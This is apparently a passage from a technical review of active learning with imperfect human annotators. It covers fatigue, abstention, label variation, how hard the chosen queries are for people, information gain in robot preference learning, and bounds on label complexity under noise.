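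Mortágua built a simulation from this research. Each point of mood changed an annotator's accuracy by 6%, a deliberately cautious figure. Fatigue set in after 50 answers and grew with every 20 more. A program that assigned questions according to mood, fatigue and past accuracy got fewer wrong answers than one that used past accuracy alone. A program could therefore exploit such effects if they exist, but the simulation can't show how large they are in real annotators because it assumed their size.

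Fatigue matters more when one person answers everything in order. In a single long session, the annotator is most tired when answering the last questions, which the active learner chooses with its best-trained model. Asking about the same examples on another day would help, as would spreading the questions over several people.

### Declining to answer

Abstentions such as "can't tell" can also harm learning, although they don't mislead the learner as wrong labels do. In *The Effects of Reluctant and Fallible Users in Interactive Online Machine Learning*, Tegen, Davidsson and Persson simulated people who ignored up to half of the questions and people who answered up to half of them wrongly. Which behavior did more damage depended on the learning algorithm. Ignoring a question did a lot of harm in this setup because the learner then had to let 200 examples go by before it could ask again.

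The simulated people declined questions at random, but real people are more likely to decline those they find hard. The learner may then never get labels for a whole region of the pool. Asking more people helps only if some of them find those questions easier.

People also differ in how readily they abstain. Among the expert annotators who compared images for *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), one never declared a tie, and another declared one for about a quarter of pairs. Those who declared more ties agreed less with the group. In *PairPref*, at least one of the two annotators found no acceptable reply in 46 situations, but both did in only 20 of these. People who aren't allowed to abstain are still unsure, and some of them probably answer arbitrarily. Ghafouri and colleagues note that adding "I don't know" to a survey can change the distribution of answers dramatically.

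### Answering for the machine's benefit

Annotators usually know that their answers will train a system, and knowing this can change what they say. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) studied this with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split $10 and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. About half of the 213 players in the first experiment were told that their choices would train an AI they would meet in a later session. They rejected more of the unfair offers ($1 to $3) than the other players did, but the groups did not differ on offers of $4 to $6. In a second experiment, people also rejected more unfair offers when training an AI that only others would meet.

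Players received only 5% of their winnings from a single round, so turning down $3 cost them at most 15 cents. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), which reports five experiments, found that people who had trained an AI kept rejecting unfair offers even after hearing that their choices no longer trained anything. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) concluded from three more experiments that the shift towards rejecting unfair offers is mostly intuitive. Players who were calculating their own reward could have accepted the unfair offers and trained the AI to expect acceptance.

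Knowing that their choices will train an AI seems to change people's behavior only if they pay attention to how the training works. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), most people agreed to the training without reading the explanation, and they played like people who knew nothing about it. Only those who read the explanation rejected more unfair offers. Reading was voluntary, so the readers may already have cared more about fairness.

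Collecting more answers would not average this shift out, since everyone who changes moves in the same direction. Whether the shift counts as noise depends on what the learner is for. It will mislead a program meant to predict how people play the game, but if the program is meant to propose fair splits, the shifted answers may be exactly the ones its trainers wanted to give it.

### When there is no single right answer

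Some researchers object to calling disagreement noise. They use the term "human label variation" for plausible differences between annotators that are not mistakes. *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (Gruber, Alber et al., 2025) applies the idea to active learning. If six out of ten readers find a post hateful, labelling it "hateful" discards the other four readers' judgments. On this view, the model should learn the split itself, and a prediction of 60% for the post is correct, however uncertain it looks.

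Entropy sampling would keep picking posts that annotators disagree about, even though the uncertainty about them is aleatoric. Gruber and colleagues describe an alternative that first trains a separate model to predict how much annotators will disagree, then asks about the examples where the learner's own uncertainty differs most from that prediction. The learner may also need several answers to the same question. Ten answers estimate a 60–40 split with a typical error of about 15 percentage points, and a hundred reduce the error to about five.

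A split among annotators can reflect mistakes as well as differences of opinion. Gruber and colleagues observe that most work treats all variation as noise or all of it as signal, and that the reasoning easily becomes circular, because people take disagreement as a sign that a task is subjective and then use its subjectivity to justify the disagreement. One way to separate mistakes from opinions is to ask annotators to explain their labels, then judge in a second round whether each explanation is valid. This helps with errors of reasoning but adds work for every label.

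A system with one output has to aggregate people's answers at some point, whatever its designers think about truth. A filter must either remove the post or leave it up, and a chatbot must send one reply. But the system can wait to aggregate until it acts. A filter trained on the full 60–40 split can remove posts that even 30% of readers find hateful, if its operators consider that the safer mistake. A filter trained only on majority labels lacks the information to do that. A system that serves one person at a time may not need to settle disagreements between people, although it still has to deal with a user who changes their mind.

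## Are the questions a model most wants to ask the hardest to answer?

Often they are, because the same features can make a case ambiguous to both a model and a person. A good classifier gives a scrawled digit halfway between a 4 and a 9 a probability near 50% for each, and human readers hesitate over it too. A learner that chooses examples by uncertainty therefore tends to send annotators the ones they are most likely to get wrong. In one study, annotators hired through the freelance site Upwork were 5 to 7 percentage points less accurate on items chosen by entropy than on items chosen at random.

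The overlap is weaker early in training. A new classifier is uncertain about nearly everything, including hockey posts that any fan could label at a glance. As it gets more labels, this kind of uncertainty shrinks, and a larger share of the examples it still scores near 50% are also ambiguous to people.

Disagreement within an ensemble is meant to measure only epistemic uncertainty, but in pairwise comparisons it also tends to be larger when the two options are about equally good. Suppose one reward model puts option A half a point ahead of B and another puts it half a point behind. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the predicted probabilities that a person will choose A are 62% and 38%. If the two models instead put A ahead by 4.5 and 3.5 points, the probabilities are 99% and 97%. The models' estimates of the gap between A and B differ by one point in both cases, but the predicted probabilities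 are far apart only in the first.

When researchers moved from simulated annotators to real ones, they noticed that the questions a model is most uncertain about can be hard for people to answer. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022), people compared pairs of clips of simulated robots. When ensemble disagreement about a pair was highest, the two clips often looked identical to them. The researchers let people skip such pairs and added more randomly chosen ones.

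*CLARIFY* (2025) measured the effect with a simulated annotator that skipped any pair of clips too close in quality. Across four tasks, the annotator could answer only 13–32% of the pairs chosen by ensemble disagreement, compared with 32–50% of those chosen by two other methods.

### Baum and Lang's digits

The best-known failure of this kind followed some promising results. *Neural net algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries* (1991) proposed training networks on invented queries, with answers obtained "by appeal to a human expert". *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries* (Baum and Lang, 1990) reported that the method could learn to tell, with 99.7% accuracy, whether a string of 200 ones and zeros contains an odd number of ones, which a computer can answer for any string.

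In 1992 Baum and Lang tried a version of the method with people and handwritten digits. Settles's account focuses on unreadable hybrid characters, but *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) gives a fuller one. The program started from one image of each of two digits, such as a 4 and a 7. In principle, it could then find the decision boundary by repeated halving. It would show a person the blend midway between the two images, ask which digit it is, and continue in the half where the answer changes. Each step brings the search closer to the blend that is as much a 4 as a 7, which is also the hardest to label.

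Baum and Lang expected people to make many mistakes if they had to type a label for each blend. They instead let people scan through the images with a mouse and click on one "right at the edge of recognizability". The program used these clicks to place a flat boundary between the digits.

The resulting classifier did worse than three ordinary methods trained on extra labelled digits. It also did significantly worse than a rule that used no human answers and put the boundary midway between the two starting images, at right angles to the line joining them. It beat only a boundary through the same midpoint at a random angle.

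Baum and Lang concluded that people could not find the boundary, and many researchers inferred that invented queries do not work with people. Bary thinks that inference is too strong. Few people have practised finding the point where a 5 turns into a 7, and other questions might have suited them better. The program also did not use ordinary labelled examples alongside the clicks.

### Asking about real examples

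The usual response was to choose queries from a stream or pool of real examples. This gets rid of meaningless images, but uncertainty sampling still picks the examples nearest the decision boundary, so annotators see the most ambiguous of the real digits.

Bary studied a compromise in which the program invents queries by changing one detail of a real example, such as a word in a sentence. These queries should look natural to people, although changing one word can still make a sentence ambiguous.

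Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1995), in *Learning with unreliable boundary queries*, assumed that people may answer wrongly near the boundary and that typical examples lie elsewhere. They proved that a learner can still find some kinds of classifier under these conditions, including one that labels an input positive only when two linear classifiers both do. If few real inputs fall near the boundary, misplacing it slightly causes few mistakes. The assumption about typical examples would not suit a content filter that handles many borderline posts.

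### 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second?

Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019), in *Asking Easy Questions*, describe the same problem in a robot that learns what its user wants. The robot fetches plates from a kitchen table and has to find out how fast to move. At first, every speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be the user's favourite. Halving the range is the most efficient search if the answers are reliable, so the robot shows the user two movements, at 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, that hardly anyone could tell apart.

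Robots that ask questions to learn what a person values often chose those questions by *volume removal*. After each answer, the robot multiplies the weight of each hypothesis about the person's values by the probability of that answer under the hypothesis. Volume removal chooses the question that should remove the most weight on average.

Let p be the average predicted chance that the person picks the first option. If they do pick it, a share 1 − p of the weight disappears, and if they pick the second, a share p disappears. On average:

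expected volume removed = p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

This score reaches its maximum of one half when p is one half. If the two options are identical, a person will pick each of them half the time whatever they value, so p is one half. A question with identical options therefore gets the highest possible score, although a person's answer to it carries no information about their values.

Bıyık and colleagues argue that volume removal works in practice only because programs search imperfectly for the question it scores highest. The search tends to return another high-scoring question, which may be informative.

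### Why information gain prefers answerable questions

Information gain excludes the uncertainty about a person's answer that would remain even if the learner knew exactly what the person valued. When the person values the options almost equally, nearly all of the uncertainty is of this kind.

The robot's speed question makes a convenient worked example. Suppose the reward falls by one point for each metre per second away from the person's favourite speed, and that people choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula:

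| | 4.9 or 5.1 m/s? | 2 or 8 m/s? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a person whose favourite is 3 m/s picks the slower option | 55% | 98% |
| Expected volume removed | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Information gain | 0.007 bits | 0.76 bits |

Both questions divide the range of favourite speeds in half, and volume removal gives them the same score. Information gain scores the second about 100 times higher, without any extra term that rewards easy questions. A question with identical options has an information gain of zero, the lowest possible score.

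Bıyık and colleagues compared information gain with volume removal on four simulated tasks: an abstract control problem, driving a car, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching past an obstacle with a robot arm. Each task had 100 simulated users with different preferences. Choosing questions by information gain led to faster learning in all four tasks and fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions. These questions led to only slightly fewer wrong answers than random ones, which suggests that volume removal tended to choose questions that were hard to answer.

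They also tried letting the simulated users answer "about equal". Their choice model includes a smallest noticeable difference in reward, which they set at one point. The model predicts "about equal" 46% of the time when two options have the same reward, and 22% of the time when the rewards differ by two points. The extra answer helped both methods, especially volume removal, because it no longer gave identical options the top score. Information gain still performed better.

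### When to stop asking

Even easy questions take up a person's time, so Bıyık and colleagues give each question a penalty, measured in the same units as information. The learner asks the question with the highest information gain minus penalty, and stops when every question scores below zero. The penalty can depend on how long a question takes to answer or how many similar ones the person has already seen. If it depends on time, someone still has to decide how many bits a minute of the person's time is worth.

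The proof that this is the best time to stop relies on the overlap between answers, which means that several answers together carry at most the sum of the information each would carry alone. So if no single question is worth its cost now, no list of questions is worth its total cost either.

The proof covers lists of questions fixed in advance. When an active learner can choose each question after hearing the last answer, the rule can stop too early. Suppose a robot doesn't know whether its user wants help in a kitchen or a workshop. Asking which room would provide 1 bit of information and cost 1.1. The robot could also ask a follow-up question about kitchens or one about workshops, each costing 0.55. The user answers the relevant follow-up reliably and the irrelevant one at random, so until the robot knows the room, either would provide only half a bit. All three questions cost more than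 they provide, so the rule stops the robot before it asks anything. But asking about the room and then the relevant follow-up would provide 2 bits for 1.65.

The 2019 paper also guaranteed that asking the best single question each time comes close to the best possible sequence of questions. Bıyık, Losey and colleagues (2020) dropped this guarantee but kept the stopping rule in *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback*. They explained that information gain lacks a property the guarantee requires when questions depend on earlier answers.

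In simulations of all four tasks, the rule ended the questions close to the point where total information minus total cost was highest. Bıyık and colleagues had used 100 other simulated users to set the cost so that questions would end at about the time learning levelled off. They did not test the rule with people.

### What people made of the questions

Fifteen participants compared movements in the simulated driving and tossing tasks, and 12 did so with a real robot arm. Participants first ranked the features that mattered in the task, to encourage them to answer consistently. Each then answered 30 questions in random order, 15 chosen by volume removal and 15 by information gain, without knowing which method had chosen each one.

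After every question, participants rated the statement "It was easy to choose between the trajectories that the robot showed me" from 1 to 7. They found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported whether they could tell the two options apart. Volume removal produced more pairs that participants couldn't tell apart, and the difference was statistically significant in the driving and tossing tasks but not in the task with the real robot arm.

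At the end, participants in the two simulated tasks watched one movement per method, based on what the robot had learned with it. In both tasks, they preferred the movement learned through information gain (p < 0.05). Bıyık and colleagues left the real arm out of this comparison because computing its best movements would have taken too long.

With so few participants, these results establish the direction of the effect better than its size. They also show an advantage over volume removal, which has a known fault. Participants answered no randomly chosen questions, so the study cannot show that choosing questions by information gain works better than choosing them at random.

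*CRED* (2026), a later study, used the same wording for its ease ratings. Participants answered six questions in each of two robot tasks, moving objects on a table and navigating. They rated *CRED*'s questions 6.0 for ease, compared with 4.5 and 5.0 for those of two rival methods, and found them less mentally demanding.

### If the learner misjudges the person

Choosing questions by information gain avoids hard ones only if the choice model correctly predicts which ones are hard. In the robot speed example, suppose the program assumes that reward falls by 50 points per metre per second instead of one. It will then expect nearly everyone to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 without hesitation. Both questions in the table now have an information gain above 0.99 bits, so the program has no reason to avoid the one that people cannot answer. It will also treat their near-random answers as almost conclusive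 evidence.

Bıyık and colleagues acknowledge that the accuracy of the choice model limits their method. In the main experiments they fixed the model in advance, and the simulated users answered exactly as it predicted, so the robot's estimates of how hard they would find each question had to be correct. The user study is a better test, and its ease ratings suggest that the model was good enough for those tasks.

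The model's central assumption, that people struggle when two options have similar rewards, has some direct support. In *CLARIFY*, people compared robot clips whose scores on the task differed by large, medium or small amounts. As the difference grew, they answered more of the questions and got more of them right.

But people can also struggle because they don't understand what a question is about. In the 2020 study, one participant answering questions chosen by volume removal complained, "It was tricky to understand/infer what the preferences were [asking]". Two movements may differ in speed, height and distance from an obstacle at once. If one scored much higher, a choice model based only on total reward would still rate the question as easy. Bıyık and colleagues suggest giving a smaller penalty to pairs that differ mainly in one feature. They tested this in simulation, which could not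 show whether people would find such pairs easier to understand.

### Learning what people find hard

A program can also learn from people which questions they find hard. *Active Classification with Uncertainty Comparison Queries* (2020) showed annotators two images of Japanese characters and asked which was harder to label. In one trial, this separated the hard images from the easy ones early on. One annotator found comparing difficulty easier than labelling for two pairs of images but harder for a third.

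Skipped questions can provide the same information without extra work. *CLARIFY* trains a network to assign each robot clip a position, placing clips far apart if people could choose between them and close together if they skipped the pair. It uses these distances to filter out pairs that people would probably skip. From the rest, it picks the pairs on which an ensemble of reward models disagrees most.

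People tested this on a simulated walking robot, giving 100 answers in each of three training runs per method. They chose the better clip 87% of the time with *CLARIFY* and 67% of the time with ensemble disagreement alone. The robots trained with *CLARIFY* also walked better, scoring 421 on average compared with 266. Three runs is few, but the gap in walking scores is much larger than the variation between runs.

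Filtering fails if the pool contains no pairs that are both informative and easy to judge. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025), in *DAPPER*, point out that this is likely when all the clips come from one gradually trained robot controller, because its movements stay similar. Their program trains a new controller from scratch after each round of questions and asks people to compare controllers. It also learns from "can't tell" answers to predict which controllers people could choose between, and rewards each new controller for being easy to compare with earlier ones.

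In the published settings, this reward has a weight of 0.6, and the reward for movements that people seem to prefer has a weight of 0.4. The two can conflict, since a movement may be easy to compare because it is unusually bad. Even so, *DAPPER* learned from fewer questions than earlier methods, and it was the only one that kept learning reliably as Kadokawa and colleagues made the preferences harder to judge.

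### When hard questions are worth asking

Answers to the easiest questions often provide little information, because the model can already predict them. If a model is 97% sure of the answer to an easy question, a perfectly reliable reply provides only 0.19 bits on average. If the model gives even odds on a harder question that annotators get right 80% of the time, their reply provides 0.28 bits. The harder question is more informative as long as annotators get it right more than about 75% of the time.

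This calculation assumes that the learner knows how reliable the annotators are. If it treats every answer as true, it will learn the wrong answer to the harder question one time in five. A hard question can then do more harm than good, as it did for Baum and Lang.

*CLARIFY*'s own simulations suggest that hard questions can help when people skip them instead of guessing. The method that chose pairs by ensemble disagreement got the fewest usable answers, yet on all nine tasks the robots it trained did better than those trained with a basic reward model. In one task, turning a dial, they succeeded 57% of the time compared with 14%. Some of the gain may have come from using an ensemble rather than from the choice of questions. The simulated annotator also never gave a wrong answer, so hard questions were much less risky than they would be with people.

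Bıyık and colleagues cite later research in which questions chosen by information gain were easy to answer but could also lead people to think that the robot had not understood their earlier answers. For example, a robot that already knows its user likes to keep well clear of obstacles may show two movements that both pass close to one, because they differ usefully in speed. The robot then looks to the user as though it has learned nothing about obstacles.

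## How many more questions does noise cost?

The number of extra questions depends mostly on which questions people get wrong. If the error rate is the same for every question, noise multiplies the number of questions by a fixed factor. If people make more errors on questions closer to the decision boundary, as they often do, the number of extra questions rises steeply with the target accuracy.

Searching for a threshold along a line shows both effects. As before, the true answer is 0 to the left of the threshold and 1 to the right. Suppose the line runs from 0 to 1 and the learner must find the threshold to within 1/1024. With perfect answers, this takes 10 questions if each one halves the remaining interval, or on the order of a thousand labels at random points.

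If the annotator answers 20% of questions wrongly, all ten answers in the halving search will be correct only 11% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the search.

### What a noisy answer is worth

A yes-or-no answer that is wrong with probability p carries at most

1 − H(p) bits, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Engineers use the same formula for the capacity of a communication line that flips some of the bits sent along it. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) explains why it applies here. The position of the threshold is a message of log₂ n bits, where n is the number of possible positions, and the annotator's answers are the noisy line that has to carry it. With 1,024 positions the message is 10 bits long, so the learner needs at least about 10 / (1 − H(p)) questions:

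| Error rate | Most an answer can carry | Fewest questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 10 |
| 10% | 0.53 bits | 19 |
| 20% | 0.28 bits | 36 |
| 30% | 0.12 bits | 84 |
| 40% | 0.029 bits | 344 |
| 45% | 0.0072 bits | 1,384 |

When an annotator's accuracy is near 50%, the information in each answer is proportional to the square of the accuracy's distance from 50%. One answer from an annotator who is right 60% of the time therefore gives about as much information as four from annotators who are right 55% of the time.

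No method of choosing questions can beat these figures by much. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) proves that a learner allowed to fail with probability δ still needs, on average, about 1 − δ times as many questions. Accepting a 5% risk of failure therefore reduces 36 questions only to 34, the same saving as giving up before the first question in one search out of twenty.

### A search that can recover from mistakes

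The obvious remedy is to ask each question several times and take the majority answer. At an error rate of 20%, a ten-question search needs 15 answers per question to get every majority right about 96% of the time. That makes 150 answers, or about 100 if the learner stops each vote once one side has eight. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (Nowak, 2009) gives a guarantee for this method in which the number of repeats per question grows with the length of the search, since every majority must be right. Nowak conjectured, but did not prove, that this growth is unavoidable with repeated asking.

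The learner needs fewer questions if it asks each one once and never rules out any position of the threshold. In 1963 the engineer Michael Horstein proposed such a method for sending messages over a noisy line. The learner gives every possible position a weight and asks about the point that has half the weight on each side. At an error rate of 20%, it then multiplies the weight of every position that agrees with the answer by 0.8 and all other weights by 0.2, and rescales the weights to add up to one.

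Suppose the threshold is at 0.6 and the annotator gets the first question wrong:

| Question | Point asked about | Answer | Weight to the right of 0.5 afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1 (wrong) | 20% |
| 2 | 0.31 | 0 (correct) | 32% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0 (correct) | 51% |

The fourth question is about 0.51, so two correct answers have brought the search back to where the mistake happened, which plain halving would never have done.

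Horstein's rule is as good as any at reducing the learner's uncertainty, according to a result cited in *Deterministic and Probabilistic Binary Search in Graphs* (2015), but it is harder to prove how fast its errors shrink. Castro and Nowak's *Upper and Lower Error Bounds for Active Learning* describes a 1974 version by Burnashev and Zigangirov that restricts the questions to evenly spaced points. At an error rate of 20%, its chance of missing the right stretch after n questions is at most 1,024 × 0.9ⁿ, which falls below 5% after 95 questions. At an error rate of 40%, the same guarantee takes 978 questions. Both figures are less than three times the minimum in the table, and *Noisy Sorting Capacity* (2022) cites later algorithms that come very close to the minimum when the search is long.

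The method also works in more than one dimension. Nowak proved a similar guarantee for choosing among N classifiers, with a number of questions proportional to log N. The classifiers must meet a geometric condition that lets the learner find questions that split them fairly evenly. Linear classifiers meet it if the learner can ask about any point. When people answer the questions, asking about any point again leads to invented queries such as Baum and Lang's blended digits.

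### How realistic is a constant error rate?

All these guarantees assume bounded noise, which means that the annotator is right more than half the time on every question, by some fixed margin. Kääriäinen (2006), in *Active Learning in the Non-realizable Case*, proved that any active learning algorithm designed for perfect answers can be adapted to bounded noise and keep its exponential advantage over random labelling. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) describes the number of questions as "essentially unchanged (up to constant and log factors)". But the constant can be large, such as 34 in the threshold search at an error rate of 40%.

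The learner doesn't have to know the exact error rate. Nowak's method is safe as long as the assumed rate is at least as high as the real one. If the assumed rate is too low, the learner gives each answer too much weight and can become confident in a wrong conclusion.

Independence is a harder condition for people to meet. The theory assumes that the error in each answer is independent of the others, even when the same question is repeated. An annotator who follows a rule of thumb will repeat the same mistakes, and Bayesian updating will not correct them. If the rule puts the boundary in the wrong place, the algorithm will quickly converge on the wrong boundary.

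The error rate is also unlikely to be constant. It might be for a sensor that occasionally glitches, but people usually make more mistakes on close cases. Kääriäinen doubted that bounded noise was any more realistic than no noise.

### When answers get worse near the boundary

A learner that searches well asks most of its questions close to the threshold. If the annotator's error rate approaches 50% there, each answer gives less information as the search nears the threshold.

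Castro and Nowak studied a case in which the chance of the answer 1 rises in a straight line through the threshold:

P(answer is 1 at x) = 1/2 + (x − θ)/2

At a distance of 0.2 from the threshold θ, the annotator errs 40% of the time, and the learner needs about 34 answers to collect one bit of information. At 0.02, the error rate is 49% and the learner needs about 3,500 answers per bit. At 0.002, it needs about 350,000.

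To describe how quickly answers get worse, theorists use a condition named after the statistician Alexandre Tsybakov. In the one-dimensional form used by Castro and Nowak, in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, it is

|P(answer is 1 at x) − 1/2| ≥ c × |x − θ|^(κ − 1)

for points near the threshold. The number c is a positive constant, and κ (kappa) is the noise exponent. When κ is 1, the right-hand side is just c, which is bounded noise. When κ is 2, the annotator's margin over guessing shrinks in proportion to the distance, as in the straight-line example. When κ is above 2, answers are close to coin flips over a wider stretch.

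Castro and Nowak worked out how fast the *excess error* can fall. This is the difference between the learner's error rate and that of the best possible classifier, measured on the annotator's own answers. In the worst case for each κ, after n labels it falls no faster than

- n^(−κ/(2κ − 2)) if the learner chooses its questions and κ is above 1
- n^(−κ/(2κ − 1)) if it labels random points

Algorithms exist that reach these rates, apart from a logarithmic factor in the first. The table turns the rates into the number of labels needed to cut the excess error to a tenth:

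| Noise exponent κ | Chosen questions | Random points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a fixed number more | 10 times as many |
| 1.5 | 4.6 times as many | 22 times as many |
| 2 | 10 times as many | 32 times as many |
| 3 | 22 times as many | 46 times as many |
| Very large | 100 times as many | 100 times as many |

Choosing which points to label gives an exponential advantage only in the first row. In the other rows it still helps, but the advantage is a power of n whose exponent shrinks as κ grows. When the probability of each answer barely changes near the threshold, the answers don't help the learner choose points, so it might as well label them at random.

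When κ is 2, getting the excess error down to 1/1024 takes on the order of 1,000 chosen questions or 33,000 random labels, ignoring constant factors. With perfect answers, it took 10 chosen questions or 1,000 random labels.

Castro and Nowak simulated the straight-line case 1,000 times, placing the threshold at random each time. The learner that chose its questions did better than the one that didn't at every number of labels, and both learners' errors fell at the predicted rates.

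### Which errors count

Excess error compares the classifier with what people answer, so a slightly misplaced threshold adds almost nothing to it if people would have split nearly evenly on the examples between that threshold and the best one. This makes excess error a suitable measure for questions with no right answer beyond what people think.

Excess error is a poor measure for questions with a definite answer that people struggle to see, such as whether a faint line on an X-ray is a fracture, because the learner mislabels every example between the true threshold and its estimate. When κ is 2, excess error is proportional to the square of the distance between the two. Locating the threshold to within 1/1024 therefore takes on the order of a billion random labels or a million chosen questions, and even a million is impractical.

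### Conditions behind the rates

Castro and Nowak's proofs assume that the learner can ask about any point, or has a pool dense enough that being limited to it makes no difference. They also assume that the answers are independent and that the majority answer switches exactly once along the line. The algorithm needs κ and c in advance to set the spacing of its questions.

One of the evenly spaced points may lie almost on the threshold, where the answers are useless, so the algorithm divides its questions among three slightly shifted grids. At most one grid can have a point too close to the threshold, so the algorithm uses an estimate on which at least two grids agree.

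*Noise-adaptive Margin-based Active Learning and Lower Bounds under Tsybakov Noise Condition* (Wang and Singh, 2016) shows that a learner with a fixed budget and a linear classifier doesn't need to know the noise level. Its algorithm divides the budget evenly into rounds, asks only about examples in a band around the current boundary, and narrows the band after each round. The paper also proves that the polynomial limit remains even when the data are spread uniformly over a ball, so the limit doesn't depend on the data having an awkward shape.

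For more flexible boundaries in many dimensions, choosing questions can improve the rate only slightly. Castro and Nowak's rates become n^(−κ/(2κ + ρ − 2)) for chosen questions and n^(−κ/(2κ + ρ − 1)) for random ones, where ρ is the number of dimensions minus one, divided by a measure of the boundary's smoothness. With 11 dimensions, the least smooth boundary they allow, and κ equal to 2, the rates are n^(−1/6) and n^(−2/13). Cutting the excess error to a tenth then takes a million times as many labels with chosen questions and 3.2 million times as many with random ones.

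Hanneke and Yang (2014) proved in *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* that, under Tsybakov noise, choosing which examples to label takes fewer labels than random selection once the target error is small enough. The result holds for any family of classifiers with limited flexibility, such as linear ones, leaving aside the extreme values of the noise parameters. With perfect answers, by contrast, some of these families gain essentially nothing from active learning in the worst case. Their method asks about the same examples repeatedly but limits the number of questions about the noisiest ones.

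It is an open question whether real annotators follow Tsybakov's condition. They make more errors on close cases, which fits its general shape. Castro and Nowak think κ = 2 is the most likely value in practice, because any imprecision in measuring the examples smooths out a sudden jump in the answers. But this argument is about measurement, and an annotator's κ would have to be estimated separately for each task. The condition also requires the majority answer to be right on both sides of the boundary, but a bias shared by annotators can make it wrong.

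### When the best available classifier is often wrong

Tsybakov's condition limits how many hard examples there can be. Kääriäinen considered what happens without any such limit, when even the best classifier the learner could choose errs at some rate ν (nu). To get within ε of that rate, the learner may need a number of labels on the order of

ν² / ε²

A content filter illustrates the reason. Suppose readers split almost evenly on one kind of post, which makes up 20% of all posts, and the rest are obvious. The filter must give every post of this kind the same label, so even the better label is wrong for nearly half of them, and ν is about 10%. If readers split 52.5% to 47.5%, choosing the minority label makes the filter wrong on another 5% of these posts, or 1% of all posts.

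To get within 1% of the best filter, the learner therefore has to determine which side has the majority, which is the same as determining which side a slightly biased coin favors. This takes about 1,100 answers for 95% confidence. For a target of 0.1%, the relevant split is 50.25% to 49.75%, and the learner needs about 108,000 answers. Choosing better questions doesn't reduce these numbers, because every useful question gives equally little information.

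Perfect annotators would not necessarily help. Suppose each post of this kind has a definite right answer, but the answer depends on details that none of the learner's classifiers can use. The learner then can't predict the answers any better than coin flips, so the same calculation applies. Almost every model is a simplification, so this assumption is more realistic than bounded noise.

Kääriäinen's bound shows that no algorithm can guarantee exponential savings on every problem when ε is far below ν. *Importance Weighted Active Learning* (2008) proved a stronger, more general lower bound. Neither result rules out rapid progress at the start, when ε is still about as large as ν. The bound then requires only a constant number of labels, and choosing which questions to ask can still help the learner find the obvious part of the boundary quickly.

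The bound also allows a smaller reduction in labels when ε is small. Random labelling then needs on the order of ν/ε² labels, so choosing which examples to label could reduce the number by a factor of up to about 1/ν, or tenfold if the best error rate is 10%. Hanneke's *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) describes early guarantees for this setting as at best a constant-factor improvement. *Optimal Learning Under Tsybakov Noise* (2026) cites a later Hanneke paper, *Agnostic active learning is always better than passive learning* (2025). "Agnostic" means learning without assuming that any available classifier is right.

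### Annotators who decline near the boundary

Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2016) proved in *Active Learning from Imperfect Labelers* that a learner can need far fewer questions if people are allowed to answer "can't tell", even though it gets fewer labels. This can happen when people abstain more often as questions get closer to the boundary, because the abstentions then show where the boundary is.

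The algorithm keeps an interval that should contain the threshold and repeatedly asks about the three points that divide it into quarters. If people answer significantly more often at the left-hand point than at the middle one, the threshold must be closer to the middle point, so the algorithm discards the leftmost quarter. It applies the same test on the right, and also compares the ordinary labels in case they show sooner which quarter to discard. Each round leaves three quarters of the interval, so about 22 rounds are enough to locate the threshold to within 1/1024.

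Suppose people answer questions at a distance Δ from the threshold at a rate proportional to Δ^α, and when they answer, their accuracy exceeds chance by an amount proportional to Δ^β. As questions approach the threshold, a larger α makes the response rate fall faster, and a larger β makes the answers unreliable faster. An earlier algorithm needed on the order of (1/ε)^(α + 2β) questions to locate the threshold within ε. Yan and colleagues' algorithm needs on the order of (1/ε)^α, apart from logarithmic factors.

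With α and β both equal to 1 and a target of 1/1024, the difference is between a billion questions and a thousand, again leaving out constants. Learning from the labels takes so many questions because, at a distance of about a thousandth from the boundary, people answer only one question in a thousand, and it takes about a million answers to tell which label is in the majority. But doubling the distance doubles the answer rate, and a few thousand questions are enough to detect that change.

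The algorithm doesn't need to know α or β, but the abstention rate must keep rising all the way to the boundary. Yan and colleagues give an example in which people abstain 68% of the time everywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. Once the search enters that stretch, the abstentions provide no further guidance, so the learner has to rely on the labels.

People probably abstain more near the boundary in many tasks, as they did when comparing robot clips for *CLARIFY*. The proof also requires abstention to depend only on the distance from the boundary, so that people hesitate equally on both sides. A moderator who is reluctant to call a post hateful, and answers "can't tell" in mild cases, would probably not meet this requirement. The abstentions would then peak on the hateful side, and the learner would put the boundary in the wrong place. Annotators who differ in how readily they abstain also cause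 a problem, unless each of them answers at all three points.

### Learners that decline to predict

The learner can abstain too. A program that reads medical scans might pass the unclear ones to a specialist instead of guessing. Zhu and Nowak (2022), in *Efficient Active Learning with Abstention*, showed that abstaining restores exponential savings in the number of questions, without any condition on how noisy the answers are.

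The classifier receives a penalty of 1 for a wrong prediction and 1/2 − γ for abstaining, where γ (gamma) is a small number such as 0.01. If people split 50.5% to 49.5% on a case, a classifier that knows the majority answer still errs 49.5% of the time, for an average penalty of 0.495. The penalty for abstaining is only 0.49, so the learner gains nothing by finding out which side has the majority and avoids Kääriäinen's bent-coin problem.

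For each example in a stream, the algorithm works out a range for the probability that people would answer "yes". It does this by keeping every prediction function that fits the earlier answers almost as well as the best one. With γ set at 0.05, three examples might look like this:

| Range for the probability of "yes" | What the learner does |
|---|---|
| 0.60 to 0.90 | Predicts "yes" and doesn't ask |
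| 0.46 to 0.54 | Abstains and doesn't ask |
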